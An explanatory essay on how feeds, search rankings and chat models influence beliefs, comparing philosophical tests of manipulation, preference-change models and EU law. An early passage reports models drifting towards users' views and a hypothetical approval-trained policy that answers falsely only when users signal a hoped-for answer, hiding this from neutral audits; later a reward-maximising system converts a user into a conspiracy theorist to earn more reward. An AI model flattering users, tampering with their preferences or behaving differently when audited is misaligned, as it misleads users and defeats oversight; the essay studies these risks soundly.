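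A feed can only select from existing posts, whereas a chat model can write a new answer for each person. But a user can also ask a chat model to argue the opposite side and get an answer immediately, which few feeds allow.

Some evidence suggests that models shift towards users' views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, models that argued against people moved 1.2 points towards the human's side on a five-point scale, usually ending up closer to neutral. Changing position can be a fair response to a good argument, so this does not prove flattery. The experiments on ranked-choice voting and political research tested the effects of a flattering or agreeable model, but not whether training on approval produces one. Cheng (2025) argues that unwarranted affirmation poses risks in personal advice that it does not pose in factual searches, because people who ask for advice often hope for an outside opinion.

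Checking a model's average accuracy would not reveal the problem. In the supplement example, the winning policy answers correctly 95% of the time, and an auditor who asked the question without mentioning a purchase would always get the correct answer. To find the false answers, the auditor would have to ask the same question while posing as different kinds of users, including some who make clear what answer they hope for.

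## When influence on beliefs and values counts as manipulation

Something has to come first on a results page, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some dish at eye level. Any order would influence people, but they can still object to the one chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

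Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for telling manipulation from acceptable influence, but the tests give conflicting results when applied to rankings and feeds. Two invented cases show where the results differ.

Maria is choosing between two candidates for mayor. An engineer at a search company wants one of them to win and secretly moves pages that praise him to the top of the results. Maria reads four of those pages and votes for him.

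Tom uses a feed that a company has trained to attract replies. He replies most often to posts that annoy him, so over a year his feed fills with posts about politicians he dislikes. He becomes angrier and spends more time on politics, although nobody at the company wanted either change.

| Test | Maria's search results | Tom's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the influence? | Yes | No person did |
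| Was it hidden? | Yes | Partly |
| Did it damage the person's reasoning? | Probably | Probably |
| Did it harm the person? | Perhaps not | Probably |
| Would the person reject it on reflection? | Probably | It may depend on when we ask him |

### Intent, incentive and carelessness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Under this definition, the engineer manipulates people because she exploits their trust in the top results. Tom's feed does not manipulate him, because no one intended to make him angry.

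*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers what could replace human intent as a criterion for manipulation in cases like Tom's. One candidate is whether the system has an incentive to manipulate, but a system may never learn to act on that incentive, and a system without it could still manipulate someone by chance.

They therefore also define intent for software, without claiming that software has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. One way to check is to alter the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose engineers retrained Tom's feed on simulated users whom no post could make angrier. If the feed still showed them annoying posts, it had been selecting those posts only for the immediate replies. If it stopped, making users angrier had been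 part of how it increased its reward. By this test, X's ranking formula probably doesn't intend to change its users, because it scores each post by the immediate response. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained would count as intending to, because it polarised users to get more clicks later.

If influence had to be planned to count as manipulation, many harmful feeds would not qualify. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from what the designers wanted, what the product is for, or what effects they could have foreseen, as courts do in negligence cases. Under that approach, a company that knew its feed made people angrier and didn't change it would be responsible.

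In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for it. The company wants Tom to reply and doesn't care whether the posts give him a good reason to, so by this definition it manipulates him into replying. But it never aimed to change his politics, so the definition doesn't strictly cover that change, which is the effect that worries critics most.

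On Klenk's account, a deliberate slant also doesn't always count as manipulation. If the engineer carefully chose the pages that gave the best reasons to vote for her candidate, she wasn't careless about reasons. Susser and colleagues would still object, because she hid what she was doing.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They think this matters because people can take known influences into account when they decide. Maria couldn't do this because she had no way to see what the engineer had done.

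Tom's case is less clear. He knows that software chooses his posts and that the company wants his attention, but not that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether people must be unaware of how a system decides, of how its developers trained it, or of its existence. They doubt one answer would suit every situation.

Klenk argues that manipulation can be entirely open. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still ends up resenting the left and the media more. Her case would not count as manipulation if manipulation had to be hidden.

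Klenk also objects that, under the hidden-influence definition, whether an influence counts as manipulation depends on whether the victim is aware of it. In the British election experiment by Epstein and colleagues, the slanted ranking won votes both among people who saw a warning banner and among those who didn't, but by this definition it manipulated only those who saw no banner. Defenders could accept this, since the banner gave people a fair chance to discount what they read. Klenk worries that governments would then favor educating the public over restraining the manipulators.

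Susser and colleagues reply that open attempts to tempt people or make them feel guilty are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Neither category fits Marianne, who dislikes the influence but could close Twitter at any time. People can recognise an influence, disapprove of it and still give in to it, for example by scrolling past their bedtime.

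Other philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden, which separates the two cases more sharply. A search engine presents its results as the most relevant ones, so the engineer conceals her purpose. Tom's company is open about wanting people to stay on its site.

### Reasoning and harm

Another view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, but not Maria's case, because she read four articles and thought about them. A looser version would count any influence that isn't a rational argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a date.

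In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a more useful version, in which manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on things that matter less to the decision. The standard for attention is especially relevant to rankings, because Maria's problem was that she read only one side, even though every page she read may have been accurate.

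Philosophers disagree about who sets these standards. Some say that manipulators must themselves regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others say that it must actually be faulty. Only the second version could apply to a feed, because a feed cannot regard Tom's anger as faulty. Somebody would then have to judge how angry Tom ought to be, and strong anger may be justified if a politician he dislikes has taken bribes.

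Testing for harm gives almost the opposite results to testing for intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. If Maria's candidate turns out to be a good mayor, the engineer may not have harmed Maria, though the engineer has still damaged the fairness of the election. Tom, however, has lost a year of evenings and feels worse. *Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that one extra session may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but the sessions can add up to years.

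Manipulation seems objectionable even when it benefits the person, so few philosophers think that harm is the only thing wrong with it. A more common explanation, also disputed, is that it undermines autonomy, or people's control over their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers who say that technology reduces autonomy need to test the claim. Manipulation may even support autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who manipulates a woman into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner.

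Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulation, so that they don't have to judge which influence is harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that under this definition, software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulative. Such software is meant to change what pupils believe about maths, and pupils can agree to it.

### Compared with what?

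Most of these tests depend on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare a system with one that does nothing. Let θ_t stand for everything about a person at time t that affects how he judges things, including his preferences, beliefs and moods. A system influences him if

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | system) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

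The likely course of his preferences over H steps differs from the course they would have taken if the system had done nothing.

It is hard to say what doing nothing means for a feed. It could mean showing random posts, which Carroll and colleagues used in an earlier paper as a stand-in for having no recommender. It could also mean showing the newest posts first, or the user could switch to a competitor's feed or leave social media. Suppose Tom's hostility to the other party rises from 40 to 50 out of 100 during his year with the engagement feed. The other scores in the table, also invented, show where he would have ended up under each alternative.

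| Comparison | Tom's hostility | Effect of the engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Tom a year earlier | 40 | +10 |
| Random posts | 43 | +7 |
| No social media | 45 | +5 |
| Newest posts first | 47 | +3 |
| A competitor's feed | 55 | −5 |

Which row matters depends on the question. Tom needs the +5 to decide whether to leave social media, while a regulator considering a rule about chronological feeds needs the +3. The competitor could truthfully say that Tom's hostility rose by ten points on its rival's feed, and the rival could truthfully say that its feed made him less hostile than the competitor's would have.

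None of these baselines is neutral. If we compare Tom with his earlier self, we attribute to the feed changes that would have happened anyway, and we count a news feed that kept him well informed as a distortion. A chronological feed shows more from people who post often, and in the 2020 experiment on Facebook it showed more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed. The "natural" course of Tom's opinions may not be worth protecting either. If television would have made him more hostile, a feed that kept him at 40 would count as having changed him.

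It is also hard to define a neutral search ranking. Without any ranking, people could hardly find pages, and alternating between two sides gives a weak case as much space as a strong one. Maria's case is easier because we can compare the engineer's version with the company's ordinary ranking. A deliberate slant usually departs from a standard the company claims to follow, whereas a feed that drifts towards outrage may be following the company's standard exactly.

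### Which self should judge?

Suppose that after a year Tom is glad he became so interested in politics, although he would have hated the idea beforehand. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine cases like this by extending the standard mathematical model of a system that makes a series of decisions. The standard model scores every outcome with one fixed reward function, whereas their function R_θ depends on the person's state θ, which the system's actions can change.

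In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before seeing any, he values each showing at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, three showings score as follows.

| Who judges | First showing | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
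| Bob as he is at each showing | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A feed that maximises total clicks resembles the middle row, because each click comes from the person as he is at that moment. Converting Bob would increase its total if it could show him at least three items. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person can provide a higher average reward than the original ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change him.

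Letting the original Bob decide has two drawbacks, although it seems safer. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. The original self can also want something that makes the later self miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

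The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

| What the system aims for | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Approval from the person at each moment | It can gain by making people easier to please |
| Approval from the person at the end | It can make any change that the changed person will approve of |
| Approval from the person at the start | It can trap people in old preferences, or make their later selves unhappy |
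| Approval from the person as he would have become without it | It cannot help him improve on that course |
| Approval at each moment, without altering the course of his preferences | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Approval of the next action only | It may still use clickbait, and is less capable |
| Approval according to one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
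| An outcome that every possible self considers at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last objective is the researchers' own proposal. If EU_θ is the total reward that a person in state θ would expect, then a system is acceptable only if

EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the systems that pass, designers would choose one where any alternative that is better for some of a person's selves is worse for others. This rule would allow a tutor to change a pupil's mind if the pupil would welcome the result both before and after being taught. It would forbid showing Bob any conspiracy theories, because his original self objects, and for the same reason it would forbid a lesson he does not want now but would later be grateful for.

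Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If Bob dreaded statistics until a course made him like it, the table above would look the same, but few people would accuse his teacher of manipulation. Whether influence counts as manipulation must therefore depend on something other than the numbers, perhaps how the change came about or whether the new beliefs are true.

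The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count.

### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that the system should find out what people think about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a programme as a guilty pleasure and wish she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, whereas a similar change in Tom might be unwelcome. Both changes would appear in the data as preference shifts.

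People also care about how they change. Someone might be happy to become more interested in politics by reading history, but not by being provoked for a year. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could forecast how an item would affect a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users its estimate of their preferences so that they could correct it. Asking permission in this way goes further than ranking posts by whether people say they want to see them, because someone can want to see a post without wanting to become the kind of person who enjoys it.

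Film classifications describe a film's content but don't predict how it will affect the viewer. To ask for meaningful consent, a platform would need to predict how weeks of recommendations will affect a particular person, and nobody has shown they can do this reliably. Asking about every item would also be too burdensome. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking a simpler question, such as how much time people would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

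These two answers would settle many cases. If Tom wanted more politics in January and is glad of it in December, there is little reason to object on his behalf. If he answers no both times, the company has no excuse. If the answers conflict, it is still unclear whether his January or December view should decide the matter.

A recommender could also change what people want to want, and then satisfy the new wish with their full consent. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this danger but say nobody knows how easy it would be. Such wishes tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both. Companies also have reasons to ignore what users say they want to want, since many users may want to spend less time on their products. And some wishes don't deserve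 help, such as a man's wish to hate his neighbours more.

### What the law prohibits and requires

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these tests. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

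The engineer acted on purpose and impaired Maria's ability to make an informed choice, but a prosecutor would have to show that a changed vote was likely to cause somebody significant harm. In Tom's case, harm might be easier to show, but purpose would be much harder. The article covers effects as well as aims, which helps his case, but the word "purposefully" still applies to the technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written before the law was final, proposed identifying purposeful techniques by looking at incentives, intent and covertness. It also warned against relying too much on covertness, because guilt trips and other emotional manipulation can be obvious.

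Laws differ on whether manipulation requires intent. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, but the United Kingdom has no such requirement. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, but courts still treat it as important evidence, and there is little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm. Personalisation makes proof harder, because courts often ask how a reasonable person would have responded to an advertisement, and that test is less useful if a company aimed the advertisement at one person at one moment. The company may also be unable to recover what that person saw.

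The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies duties in advance, which largely avoids the question of intent. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to elections, public debate and mental health. These duties could cover a feed like Tom's even though nobody meant to make him angry. They would also cover Maria's search engine if it were large enough. But they concern risks to society, so a court could not determine from them whether the engineer had manipulated her.

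Article 38 requires the same large companies to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests. A chronological feed is one example. But the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching to one after a year might not undo what had happened to Tom. He might still see posts from many of the same angry people because he would still be following them.
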